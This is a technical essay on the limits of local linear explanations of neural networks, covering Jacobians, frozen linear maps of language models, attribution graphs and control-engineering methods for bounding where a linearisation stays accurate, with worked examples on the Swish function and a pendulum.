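# How far local linear explanations of neural networks can be trusted

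## What is a local linear explanation, and what does it claim?

A local linear explanation approximates a neural network near one particular input. The network is a nonlinear function with up to billions or trillions of trained parameters, while the approximation is a single matrix. Multiplying a change in the input by this matrix gives a predicted change in the output. Researchers like such matrices because each entry relates one component of the input to one component of the output, and the contributions add up. But because the network is not linear, the matrix can match it only in some respects and only over some distance.

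### The network as a function

A neural network takes a list of numbers $x$ and returns another list $f(x)$. Most networks alternate between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a nonlinear function to the result. Without the nonlinear steps, the whole network would be equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix, so there would be no need to approximate it.

Language models use a design called the transformer, which takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) describes the later steps. The model keeps one vector, the residual stream, at every token position, and each layer takes that vector as input and adds its output to it. After the last layer, a fixed "unembedding" matrix converts the vector into logits, one score for every token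 in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives probabilities for the next token.

The nonlinearity inside the layers comes from attention, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) and normalisation. Attention moves information between positions by computing weights over the current and earlier positions and taking a weighted sum of vectors from them. The MLP works on one position at a time. In most current models it is gated, meaning that it computes two numbers for each hidden unit and multiplies them, so that one scales the other. Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size.

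In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden (2025) writes all of these operations as $A(x) \cdot x$, where $A(x)$ depends on the input $x$ and is made up of attention weights, gates and normalisation factors. If these are held fixed, the rest of the computation is linear. But they change with the input, which is why local linear explanations can fail.

### The Jacobian acts on the deviation

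Pick an input $x_0$, the operating point, and move away from it by a deviation $d$. Then

$$f(x_0 + d) = f(x_0) + J d + r(d).$$

$J$ is the Jacobian, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$ at $x_0$. In a simple layered network, the chain rule makes $J$ a product with one factor per layer, each a weight matrix scaled by the slopes of that layer's nonlinear functions (Moon, 2025, *From Black-Box to White-Box*). A unit whose slope is near zero at $x_0$ contributes almost nothing to this product.

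The last term, $r(d)$, is the remainder, which is the true change in output minus the change $Jd$ that the linear map predicts. For a smooth function, halving a small $d$ halves the prediction but cuts the remainder to about a quarter. The approximation can therefore be made as accurate as needed by making $d$ small enough. Calculus alone does not determine how small $d$ must be, but control engineers have procedures for working this out.

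$J$ multiplies $d$, not $x$. In terms of the whole input, the linear approximation is $Jx + (f(x_0) - Jx_0)$, and the constant in brackets need not be zero. It is zero for networks that have no additive constants and whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Transformers are not in that class. When Golden multiplied the ordinary Jacobian of the language model Qwen 3 14B by the full input for the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the product was far from the model's real output vector. This was not a failure of the Jacobian, which describes only how the output changes with departures from $x_0$, whereas Golden applied it to the whole of $x_0$. Moon avoids this confusion with a notation from control engineering: every variable in the linear model carries a $\delta$, as in $\delta y = C\,\delta h$, to mark it as a departure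 from its operating value.

### Tangent and secant

The Swish function, $f(x) = x \cdot \sigma(x)$ with $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, is enough to show how a local linear explanation can go wrong. It is a standard function in gated MLPs. It is almost equal to $x$ when $x$ is large and positive, and flattens out just below zero when $x$ is large and negative.

At $x = 2$ the output is 1.76 and the slope is 1.091. At $x = -4$ the output is −0.07 and the slope is −0.053. These are the slopes of the tangents at each point. The secant is the line through both points, and its slope is the change in output divided by the change in $x$. Between −4 and 2 the output rises by 1.83 while $x$ rises by 6, so the secant slope is 0.306, which is far from both tangent slopes.

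| Operating point | Deviation | Actual change in output | Change the tangent predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.1 | +0.1093 | +0.1091 |
| 2 | −6 | −1.83 | −6.54 |
| −4 | +0.1 | −0.0054 | −0.0053 |
| −4 | +6 | +1.83 | −0.32 |

Both tangents are accurate to about 3% or better for steps of 0.1, but for steps of 6 one overshoots by a factor of more than three and the other has the wrong sign. The wrong sign is a case of saturation, where the curve is flat and its derivative is near zero, although a large change in the input would change the output a lot. Someone who looked only at the slope at −4 would conclude that this unit hardly matters and that raising its input lowers its output slightly, which is correct for a step of 0.1 but not for a step of 6.

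On the same curve, a linear explanation can match the output exactly and still have the wrong slope. Holding the gate at its value for $x = 2$, which is $\sigma(2) = 0.881$, and multiplying by 2 gives 1.76, exactly the output. This frozen gate is another secant, drawn from zero to 2. Its slope is a fifth lower than the tangent's, so it mispredicts the effect of even the smallest change in $x$.

### Four claims

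People who present a linear map as an explanation may have any of the following in mind, and they often do not specify which.

- The exact-output claim: the map reproduces the network's output at $x_0$.
- The tiny-change claim: it predicts the response to changes small enough for the remainder to be negligible.
- The finite-change claim: it predicts the response to a change of some definite size, such as deleting a word or replacing an activation.
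- The other-inputs claim: it describes how the network computes its output on inputs other than $x_0$.

For the tangent approximation, the exact-output claim is trivially true because the formula contains $f(x_0)$, and the tiny-change claim is true by the definition of a derivative. The claims about finite changes and other inputs don't follow from these, and both are false on the Swish curve. The table shows the finite-change claim failing. The claim about other inputs fails because the map computed at 2 describes a unit that passes its input on almost one for one, while the map computed at −4 describes a unit that is practically shut. Moon found the same kind of shift in toy networks with two hidden layers or fewer than a dozen hidden units. At an operating point where units saturated, the input had less measured influence on the hidden units, and different neurons were identified as dominant.

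Direct evidence from full-sized models supports the claim that a local linear explanation holds for tiny changes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compares a transformer layer with its Jacobian and reports an error of around 5% for perturbations with a scale factor below 0.1.

An explanation can reproduce a network's output exactly without establishing how the network computed it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) rebuilt a language model's computation on a single prompt from more interpretable parts. It froze the attention patterns and normalisation factors and added correction terms for the new parts' errors, so that every activation and logit matched the original. The paper notes that this match does not guarantee the same mechanisms, and compares it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point but drifts away from it elsewhere.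 To test what it calls mechanistic faithfulness, the paper perturbed both systems and checked whether they responded alike. The responses mostly agreed in kind, with some deviations.

There is some evidence for the other-inputs claim within single layers. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) samples 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and finds that a few strong directions dominate each one, with very similar profiles of strength across inputs. Similar profiles are weaker evidence than similar matrices, since two matrices can stretch by the same amounts along different directions, so the paper also compares the dominant directions. There is more reason to doubt the claim over longer stretches of a network. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) computes Jacobians from the middle layer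 to the last in four open models and shows that the average over many prompts can look unlike any of the individual matrices.

For some purposes, a tangent is more useful than a secant, which measures the effect of a finite change. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* argues that an infinitesimal change is too small to alter how the later nonlinear steps behave, so the Jacobian picks up what an activation holds at that moment and leaves out the associations that later layers would compute from it. This is an advantage when reading the contents of an activation, but not when predicting the effect of a large intervention, which depends partly on how those later steps respond.

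### Which methods need which claim

The oldest methods in this family come from image recognition. In the 2010s, Simonyan and colleagues took the gradient of a classifier's score with respect to each pixel and displayed the result as a saliency map. These maps were noisy. Two later methods, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, average gradients over many points instead of using one. For a function of one variable, Integrated Gradients gives exactly the secant slope between a baseline and the input.

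Gradient scores are still used to rank the tokens of a language model's prompt by influence. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) defines a token's influence as the largest shift in a chosen output direction that a small perturbation of fixed size to that token's vector can cause. Taken literally, this definition needs only the tiny-change claim. But the paper tests the scores by replacing the top-ranked 5% to 20% of tokens with zeros, which is a large change. The scores matched or beat Integrated Gradients on this test in six models, though a ranking can be accurate even when the individual scores have large errors.

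Frozen maps hold gates, attention weights and normalisation factors at their current values, so they satisfy the exact-output claim by construction. Using them to predict what a different input would have done requires a further claim. Attribution patching needs the finite-change claim because it estimates the effect of swapping one internal activation for another, by multiplying their difference by a gradient. Neel Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, which introduced the technique, reported that the estimate is decent for small pieces of a model, such as the output of one attention head, but bad for the whole residual stream. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as a curvature term, quadratic in the size of the swap, plus a smaller cubic term.

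Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to a model's activations. Anyone who expects doubling the multiple to double the effect is relying on the finite-change claim across the full range of multiples. *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive* starts from this problem and examines how large the multiple can get before the linear account fails.

Average Jacobians depend more than the other methods here on the claim that a local explanation holds for other inputs. The Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues averages Jacobians over token positions and a thousand prompts. It then multiplies the entire activation by this average, without subtracting an operating point, to list the words that the activation disposes the model to say.

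### Faithfulness

Good explanations in this field are usually called "faithful". *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction, and distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. To show how much the two can differ, the paper describes a hypothetical system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they could trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

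Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so anyone who looks hard enough will always find an input on which it is wrong. One of their suggestions is to state how faithful an explanation is in particular regions of the input space.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, take this further. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, they argue, and nobody can judge accuracy without a definite claim to check. An evaluator has to decide what the explanation asserts, which comparisons bear on it and how to combine the results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) makes one such choice when it asks whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.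 A measure called infidelity makes another, and it fits linear maps particularly well:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{d}\Big[\big(s(x_0 + d) - s(x_0) - \phi \cdot d\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for the output being explained, $\phi$ is the explanation's list of importance values for the inputs, and $d$ is a deviation drawn from a distribution that the evaluator picks. If $\phi$ is the gradient at $x_0$, the quantity inside the square is the remainder $r(d)$, so infidelity is the mean squared remainder.

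Which explanation is faithful depends on that distribution. For the Swish unit at −4, two candidate explanations are the tangent slope, −0.053, and the slope of the secant to the point at 2, which is 0.306. For a step of +0.1, the tangent is nearly perfect, while the secant predicts a rise where the output falls. For a step of +6, the secant is exact and the tangent is off by 2.15.

It is therefore best to call an explanation "faithful" only when it agrees with what the network does in a stated respect and over a stated range. For example, the tangent at −4 predicts the change in this unit's output to within a tenth for steps of up to 0.3 in either direction.

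## How do control engineers decide where a linear model may be used?

Control engineers keep aircraft, cars and chemical plants near a desired condition by measuring the system and adjusting its inputs. Most of these systems are nonlinear, but engineers often design the controller with a linear model built from Jacobians. James Roberge's *Linearization*, on LibreTexts, describes such a model as accurate "over some restricted range of signal levels". One of his examples is a circuit that divides one voltage by another. According to its linear model, the circuit responds ten times faster when the divisor is 10 volts than when it is 1 volt, and it becomes unstable when the divisor is negative. The linear model is therefore of little use without knowing its operating point.

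### Equilibria and trajectories

Suppose that a system's state $x$ changes over time according to $dx/dt = F(x)$. An equilibrium is a state $x_e$ with $F(x_e) = 0$, so a system that starts there stays there. Near it, the deviation $z = x - x_e$ approximately follows

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = Az,$$

where $A$ is the Jacobian of $F$ at $x_e$. There is no constant term because $F(x_e)$ is zero. At any other point a constant remains, and it pushes the state away from the place where the engineer computed the Jacobian. For this reason the textbook that contains the chapter *Dynamic Behavior* defines linearisation only near an equilibrium.

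A pendulum with friction has two equilibria. In suitable units, its angle $a$ from the hanging position, measured in radians, and its angular velocity $w$ obey $da/dt = w$ and $dw/dt = -\sin a - w$. Linearising around the hanging position replaces $\sin a$ with $a$.

| Angle | sin(a) | a | Error relative to sin(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.1736 | 0.1745 | 0.5% |
| 30° | 0.5000 | 0.5236 | 4.7% |
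| 60° | 0.8660 | 1.0472 | 21% |
| 90° | 1.0000 | 1.5708 | 57% |

The second equilibrium is the upright position, where the slope of the sine is −1 instead of +1. Gravity pulls a pendulum that is slightly tilted from this position further from upright. The linear model for the hanging position is wrong here, because it predicts a strong pull back towards the bottom at 180 degrees, where the true pull is zero.

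How much an error matters depends on what the model is for. A frictionless pendulum that swings out to 90 degrees takes 18% longer per cycle than the linear model predicts, so after about three cycles the model puts it on the wrong side. But the model still correctly predicts that the pendulum keeps swinging around the bottom.

Engineers also linearise around motions. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* (Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese) starts from a nominal solution $x_o(t)$ and evaluates the Jacobians along it, which gives a linear model whose matrices change with time. *Dynamic Systems* (Glad, 2014) does this for a unit mass with air drag $cv^2$. When the speed is $x$ above the nominal $v_0(t)$, the linear model predicts that drag increases by $2cv_0x$. The true increase is $2cv_0x + cx^2$, so at 10% above nominal speed the linear model underestimates the increase by about 5%.

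This second kind of linearisation matches a neural network more closely. The values of the residual stream after successive layers form a trajectory, with layer number in place of time. Multiplying the layers' Jacobians, as the chain rule requires, linearises the network around that trajectory.

### Lyapunov's indirect method

The best-known result on what a linear model can establish about a nonlinear system goes back to A. M. Lyapunov, whose 1892 thesis Encyclopedia of RF and Microwave Engineering's *Stability of Nonlinear Systems* (2024) still treats as the foundation of the subject. Move the equilibrium to the origin and write $F(x) = Ax + h(x)$, where $h$ collects everything the linear model leaves out. The method requires $|h(x)|/|x|$ to approach zero as $x$ does. What follows depends on the eigenvalues of $A$, which determine whether solutions of the linear model grow or decay:

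- If every eigenvalue has a negative real part, the equilibrium is locally asymptotically stable, meaning that states which start close enough stay close and converge to it.
- If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, the equilibrium is unstable.
- If some real parts are zero and none are positive, the method is inconclusive, because the neglected terms may decide the matter.

For the pendulum with friction, the eigenvalues are −0.5 ± 0.87i at the bottom, which is stable, and 0.62 and −1.62 at the top, which is unstable. Without friction, the eigenvalues at the bottom are ±i, and the method cannot determine whether the bottom is stable.

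Dahleh and colleagues prove the stable case with an energy-like function $V(x) = x^T P x$. They choose a positive definite matrix $Q$ and solve $A^T P + PA = -Q$ for $P$. Along the true nonlinear system,

$$\frac{dV}{dt} \le -\left(\lambda_{\min}(Q) - 2\lambda_{\max}(P)\,\frac{|h(x)|}{|x|}\right)|x|^2,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. $V$ therefore falls wherever $|h(x)|/|x|$ is less than $\lambda_{\min}(Q)/2\lambda_{\max}(P)$. Since this ratio tends to zero at the origin, there must be some radius within which it is small enough. But the proof never produces a number for that radius, because the assumption about $h$ doesn't include one.

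*Feedback Linearization* gives a one-variable example in which Lyapunov's method shows that the origin is stable but not how far away the state can start and still return. In the system $dx/dt = x^2 + u$, any positive state grows without bound if there is no input. A controller therefore applies $u = -kx$, which gives $dx/dt = -kx + x^2$. The linear part is $-kx$, so by Lyapunov's method the origin is stable for every positive $k$. But the state returns to zero only if it starts below $k$, and it grows without bound if it starts above $k$. The method gives the same result for $k = 100$ and $k = 0.01$, although the second controller fails if the state is pushed from zero to 0.02.

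### Finding the size of the neighbourhood

An equilibrium's region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges to it. Computing it exactly is usually difficult, so engineers look for a smaller region that they can prove lies inside it. If $V$ falls everywhere in the set where $V \le c$, except at the equilibrium, then every trajectory that starts in that set stays there and converges to the equilibrium.

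A safe estimate of which states converge needs a complete level set of $V$ inside the region where $V$ falls. The lecture slides *Nonlinear Systems and Control* warn against claiming the whole region, because a fast-moving state can leave it while $V$ is still falling, and $V$ may then start to rise. The size of the estimate depends on how carefully the engineer does the algebra. For one two-variable system in the slides, a crude inequality proves convergence for $V < 0.618$, and a sharper one raises the limit to 0.803. Fitting the level set directly to the region where $V$ falls raises it to 2.25, which covers 3.6 times the area of the first estimate. A different $V$ would give a different estimate, and *Dynamic Behavior* cautions that such estimates can be very conservative.

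Sector bounds are useful when an engineer knows a nonlinear function only roughly. A function $h$ lies in the sector from $c_1$ to $c_2$ if $h(y)/y$, the slope of the secant from zero to $y$, always stays between those limits. The same slides show that the system $dx_1/dt = x_2$, $dx_2/dt = -h(x_1) - x_2$ converges to the origin from any starting point, for every $h$ in a sector with positive limits. The pendulum has this form with $h = \sin$, but its secant slope falls from 1 at the bottom to 0.64 at 90 degrees and zero at 180, so it has a positive lower limit only over a range that stops short of upright. When a sector holds only over a limited range, convergence is guaranteed only for trajectories that stay within that range. The Swish function from the previous section lies in the sector from 0 to 1 for all inputs, because its secant slope from zero is the gate value $\sigma(x)$, but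 that sector is too wide to be much use for prediction.

Engineers can also check a linear model by simulation, which requires less mathematics but proves less. The textbook that contains *Dynamic Behavior* simulates a cruise controller on a car climbing a 4-degree hill, once with the nonlinear equations and once with the linear model. The two runs differ only slightly, so the linear model is good enough for that hill at that speed. Engineers repeat such tests across the operating envelope, the full range of conditions the system has to handle. They often use step tests because, if the linear model holds, doubling the step should double the response and reversing the step should give the mirror image.

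*Gain-Scheduled Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (Guerrero, Lakshminarayanan and Rojas, 2025) notes that real plants rarely behave linearly across their whole operating range, because of aerodynamic and thermal effects, actuator limits and changing loads, among other causes. Gain scheduling joins several local designs, but according to *A Comparison of LPV Gain Scheduling and Control Contraction Metrics* (Wang, Tóth and Manchester, 2019), it gives only local guarantees, and engineers need a great deal of simulation or even experiments to establish stability and performance everywhere.

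### A bound on the remainder

A linear model can be inaccurate even inside the region of attraction. A pendulum with friction, released at rest from 170 degrees, settles at the bottom, although the linear model overstates the initial pull by a factor of 17. To establish where the model is accurate, engineers have to bound the remainder directly.

This takes one assumption about how fast the Jacobian changes. Suppose that $\|J(x) - J(y)\| \le L|x - y|$ for all $x$ and $y$ in some region, where $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the Jacobian. If the straight line from $x_0$ to $x_0 + d$ stays inside the region, adding up the changes along it gives

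$$f(x_0 + d) - f(x_0) = \int_0^1 J(x_0 + sd)\,d\;ds.$$

Subtracting the linear prediction $J(x_0)d$ leaves the remainder:

$$|r(d)| = \left|\int_0^1 \big(J(x_0 + sd) - J(x_0)\big)\,d\;ds\right| \le \int_0^1 Ls|d|^2\,ds = \frac{L}{2}|d|^2.$$

Now take a push of length $\rho$ along a unit vector $u$. The predicted change has size $\rho|Ju|$ and the remainder is at most $L\rho^2/2$, so the error relative to the prediction is at most $L\rho/(2|Ju|)$. It stays within a tolerance $t$ as long as

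$$\rho \le \frac{2t\,|Ju|}{L}.$$

The radius depends on the direction $u$. It is large where $Ju$ is large and shrinks to zero as $Ju$ approaches zero, which happens at saturation.

The formula also gives the radius that Lyapunov's method leaves unspecified. Replacing $|h(x)|$ with $L|x|^2/2$ shows that $V$ decreases whenever the state is within $\lambda_{\min}(Q)/(L\lambda_{\max}(P))$ of the equilibrium, except at the equilibrium itself. For the pendulum with friction, where $L = 1$, choosing the identity matrix for $Q$ gives a radius of 0.55. The largest level set of $V$ that fits inside this radius guarantees that the pendulum returns to the bottom when released at rest from up to 21 degrees. It actually returns from any angle below 180 degrees, because friction only removes energy and the pendulum never has enough to go over the top.

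The accuracy bound is also conservative. The next table shows it for Swish and the hanging pendulum with a tolerance of 10%. The global $L$ is the largest rate of change of the slope anywhere, which is 0.5 for Swish and 1 for the pendulum's sine. The local $L$ is the largest rate within the stated radius.

| Operating point | Radius from global L | Radius from local L | Actual range |
|---|---|---|---|
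| Swish at 2 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 1.4 downwards, unlimited upwards |
| Swish at −4 | 0.021 | 0.29 | 0.3 |
| Hanging pendulum | 11° | 26° | 45° |

A global $L$ reflects the sharpest bend in the whole function, even if that bend is far from the operating point. Swish bends most at zero, so the guaranteed radius at −4 is only a fifteenth of the actual radius.

Depth makes the problem much worse. If two layers have Jacobians of size at most $K_1$ and $K_2$, and those Jacobians have Lipschitz constants $L_1$ and $L_2$, the chain rule bounds the constant for the pair by $L_2K_1^2 + K_2L_1$. Repeating this for 30 layers, each able to double the length of a vector, gives a bound more than $10^{17}$ times the constant for a single layer. This bound covers the worst case, in which every layer stretches and bends as much as it can, all in the same direction. A trained network may never come close to that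 case. With ReLU units, no finite $L$ holds across a kink, because the Jacobian jumps there.

An easier way to estimate $L$ is to compute the Jacobian at many sampled inputs and take its largest observed rate of change. This estimate may be below the true maximum and can never exceed it, so the resulting radius may be too large. For example, sampling Swish between −5 and −3 gives an estimate of 0.037. For a step of +6 from −4, this estimate limits the remainder to 0.67, but the actual remainder is 2.15. The true $L$ gives a limit of 9, which is correct but not much help. A sampled $L$ can still suggest how far to test, but it is not a guarantee.

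### What carries over to neural networks

The remainder bound does not involve time or stability, so it holds for a smooth network as well as for a pendulum. The practice of declaring an operating region can also be applied to networks.

Researchers can also run step tests on a neural network. They can push an activation by several set amounts in both directions, run the rest of the network and compare each change in output with $Jd$. In some ways this is easier than testing an aircraft, because the researcher has the complete equations and can restart from the same state as often as needed, at no risk to anyone. The main difficulty is the number of dimensions. The pendulum has two state variables, while an activation in a language model has thousands of components, and a test along one direction may reveal little about the others. Engineers can describe much of an aircraft's envelope with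 a few measured quantities, such as speed and altitude, but there is no obvious list of that kind for prompts.

Regions of attraction don't carry over to a forward pass, which runs through a fixed number of layers and stops, so it has no equilibrium to return to. Lyapunov's method describes behavior over unlimited time, so applying its eigenvalue test to a network's Jacobian would not show that the linear map is accurate for a perturbation of any particular size.

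The more serious difference is feedback. *Dynamic Behavior* points out that a controller designed from a linear model can keep the system close to its equilibrium, where the linear model remains valid. Feedback also makes up for errors in the model, as long as the model is good enough for the corrections to settle. If a cruise controller's linear model overstates the effect of the throttle by 20%, the first correction is too weak and the car remains below its set speed, but the controller keeps measuring the gap and adding throttle until the gap closes.

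An explanation has no such protection, because no later step reduces its error. If the tangent to Swish at 2 overstates a fall in the output more than threefold, anyone who relies on that prediction is left with the full error. An error that is harmless in a controller can therefore be unacceptable in an explanation. Language models feed each token they generate back into their input, but that loop doesn't compare the result with a linear prediction. Steering that adds a fixed multiple of a direction also lacks this protection, but it could regain some by measuring its effect and adjusting the multiple.

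## If a linear map reproduces the output exactly, does it predict the response to a change?

A linear map that reproduces the output exactly does not, in general, predict the response to a change. Many different matrices turn the same input into the same output, but they can give different outputs when the input changes. A frozen map can match an output exactly and still predict that the output will fall when it actually rises. However, frozen maps sometimes predict the effect of removing an input, which is a large change, better than derivatives do.

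### Building a frozen map

To build a frozen map, researchers write each nonlinear operation as $A(x)x$, as in the first section, and keep $A$ at its value for the operating point $x_0$. This fixes the gates, the attention weights and the divisors in the normalisation steps. Every operation then multiplies by a constant matrix, and so does any chain of operations. Let $M_\ell$ be the combined matrix for layer $\ell$, which adds its output to the residual stream. For a prompt of one token, the whole computation is

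$$A(x_0)\,x_0 = N(I + M_L)\cdots(I + M_2)(I + M_1)\,x_0,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $N$ is the frozen final normalisation. Longer prompts need one matrix per token because attention mixes positions, and the output is then the sum of the matrix products.

Deep-learning libraries can compute the frozen map automatically, without anyone multiplying these matrices by hand. One such library, PyTorch, has a "detach" command that makes it treat a chosen quantity as a constant when computing derivatives. Golden detaches everything that the frozen map holds fixed, then computes a Jacobian in the usual way. Detaching leaves the model's output unchanged but makes the derivative equal to the frozen map. The method only works if the layers have no additive constants, as is the case in many open models.

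Normalisation is a simple example of a frozen map predicting the wrong response. Doubling every component of a vector also doubles its size, so the normalised vector does not change. The frozen map still divides by the old size, so it predicts that the normalised vector doubles.

### Golden's maps of language models

Golden built frozen maps for Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The maps reproduced the models' output vectors with a relative error below $10^{-13}$ in double-precision arithmetic, which is little more than rounding error. Computing the full Llama 3.2 3B map for an eight-token prompt took about 10 seconds.

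To interpret these maps, Golden breaks each matrix into singular vectors, which express it as a sum of simple steps. Each step measures the input along one direction, scales the result and writes it along one output direction. Golden decodes output directions into tokens with the unembedding matrix, and input directions by finding the tokens with the most similar input vectors. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The leading output directions decode to "most" and "first", and the input directions to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with tokens that have no clear connection to the prompt. In Qwen 3 14B, which predicts "only", words about bridges appear by layer 25, before "only" becomes prominent. Some directions a few layers later decode to "Saddam", "Mosul" and "Kuwait".

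A few directions account for most of each map's effect. Golden measures this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, which equals 1 when a single direction accounts for the whole effect. Over 100 short phrases, the map for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. Golden concludes that language models operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces, but each map applies to only one prompt. The leading directions change from prompt to prompt, so the model as a whole may use many more dimensions than any one map.

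Golden also used frozen maps to steer model output. The method takes a middle layer's map for the phrase "The Golden Gate", which the model continues with "Bridge". It applies this map to the token vectors of an unrelated prompt and blends the result with the layer's normal activation. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Gemma 3 12B, given a prompt about a trip to New York, generated text about a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge".

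These results count against the map as a prediction of what the model does with other inputs, though Golden may be right that they show the map captures real semantic content. The steering works because the Golden Gate map wrongly predicts the layer's activation for the painting prompt. If the prediction had been correct, blending it with the actual activation would have changed nothing. The paper presents only three examples, as pilot results, which are too few to show how often the method works.

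### What freezing leaves out of the response

When the input changes, both factors in $A(x)x$ change. To first order, the response to a deviation $d$ is

$$Jd = A(x_0)\,d + (\text{change in } A \text{ caused by } d)\;x_0.$$

A frozen map keeps only the first term. It equals the Jacobian where the second term is zero, as in ReLU networks without additive constants, whose gates stay fixed until a unit switches on or off. For Swish, also known as SiLU, the two terms are

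$$f'(x) = \sigma(x) + x\,\sigma(x)\big(1-\sigma(x)\big).$$

The two terms of the slope cancel at $x = -1.278$, where the curve has its minimum. The true slope there is zero, but the frozen gain is 0.218. The next table compares both predictions with the actual response.

| Deviation from −1.278 | Actual change in output | Frozen gate predicts | Tangent predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.067 | −0.218 | 0 |
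| +0.1 | +0.001 | +0.022 | 0 |
| +1 | +0.159 | +0.218 | 0 |
| +1.278 | +0.278 | +0.278 | 0 |

For a step of +0.1, the frozen gate predicts about 19 times the true change. For a step of −1, its prediction has the wrong sign, since any step away from a minimum raises the output. But for a step of +1.278, which takes the input to zero, the frozen gate is exactly right, while the tangent predicts no change. The frozen gate is a secant from zero, so it always gives the correct effect of setting this unit's input to zero.

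Golden acknowledges that a frozen map is accurate only at its operating point, and that the map a short distance away would be very different. He argues that this matters less for language models, because prompts consist of discrete tokens and there is no obvious need to explore the space between token vectors. But discrete tokens make the problem harder. If the smallest possible edit to a prompt replaces one token vector with another, every edit is a finite change, and even a map that was right about tiny changes might fail.

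### Many maps fit the same output

Exact reconstruction is a weak test because it imposes few conditions on the map. Each row of the map produces one component of the output, so matching that component gives one equation for the row's entries. In Llama 3.2 3B, each token's vector has 3,072 components, so with eight tokens a row has 24,576 entries, and infinitely many rows satisfy the equation. For a single token with input $x_0$ and output $y_0$, one solution is the matrix $y_0x_0^T/|x_0|^2$, which maps $x_0$ exactly to $y_0$. Computing this matrix requires no knowledge of the network beyond $x_0$ and $y_0$.

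The product $f = x_1x_2$ is a smaller example. At the point (2, 3) its value is 6, and three different rows reproduce it:

| Row | Row times (2, 3) | Predicted effect of +0.1 in $x_1$ | Predicted effect of +0.1 in $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 0] | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| [0, 2] | 6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| [1.5, 1] | 6 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| [3, 2], the gradient | 12 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The gradient is the only row that predicts both effects correctly, and the only one that fails to reproduce the output. The row [3, 0] comes from freezing $x_2$, and [0, 2] from freezing $x_1$. Transformers contain many such products, in gated MLPs and in attention, which multiplies attention weights by values. Freezing the attention weights and leaving the values free is a choice, and freezing the values instead would reproduce the output just as exactly.

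Control engineers know this problem from linear parameter-varying (LPV) models, which are linear models whose matrices depend on scheduling variables. If those variables include the system's own state, the model is called quasi-LPV and is another case of $A(x)x$. Sadeghzadeh and Tóth (2020), in *Linear Parameter-Varying Embedding of Nonlinear Models with Reduced Conservativeness*, factor part of a nonlinear model by setting all the variables to zero, restoring them one at a time, and dividing each change in the function by the variable that caused it. For the product $x_1x_2$ at (2, 3), restoring $x_1$ first changes nothing, and restoring $x_2$ then adds 6, which gives the row [0, 2]. The opposite order gives [3, 0], and the average of the two is [1.5, 1]. They note that the factorisation depends on the order and leave open which choice is best for designing a controller.

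This ambiguity does less harm in control engineering because an LPV model updates its matrix as the state changes. The formulas $[x_2, 0]$, $[0, x_1]$ and $[x_2/2, x_1/2]$ all give the product exactly at every point. Their results differ from the product, and from one another, only when someone fixes their values at one point and then moves away. Similarly, for the pendulum, writing $\sin a$ as $(\sin a/a)\,a$ is exact, but freezing the factor at 90 degrees gives a gain of 0.64. The frozen model predicts that the pull keeps growing beyond 90 degrees, when it actually weakens.

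### Attribution graphs

To build attribution graphs, researchers replace a model's MLPs with more interpretable parts and apply freezing to the resulting model. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders, which imitate the MLPs using millions of units called features. Only about a hundred features are active at each token, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers simply replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with the transcoder, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts.

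For a single prompt, error corrections make the match exact, and freezing attention and normalisation makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The graph has nodes for active features, the prompt's tokens, the errors and the output logits. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight $a_s w_{st}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{st}$ is the derivative of $t$'s input with respect to $a_s$, with the nonlinear parts held constant. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if that total passes a threshold.

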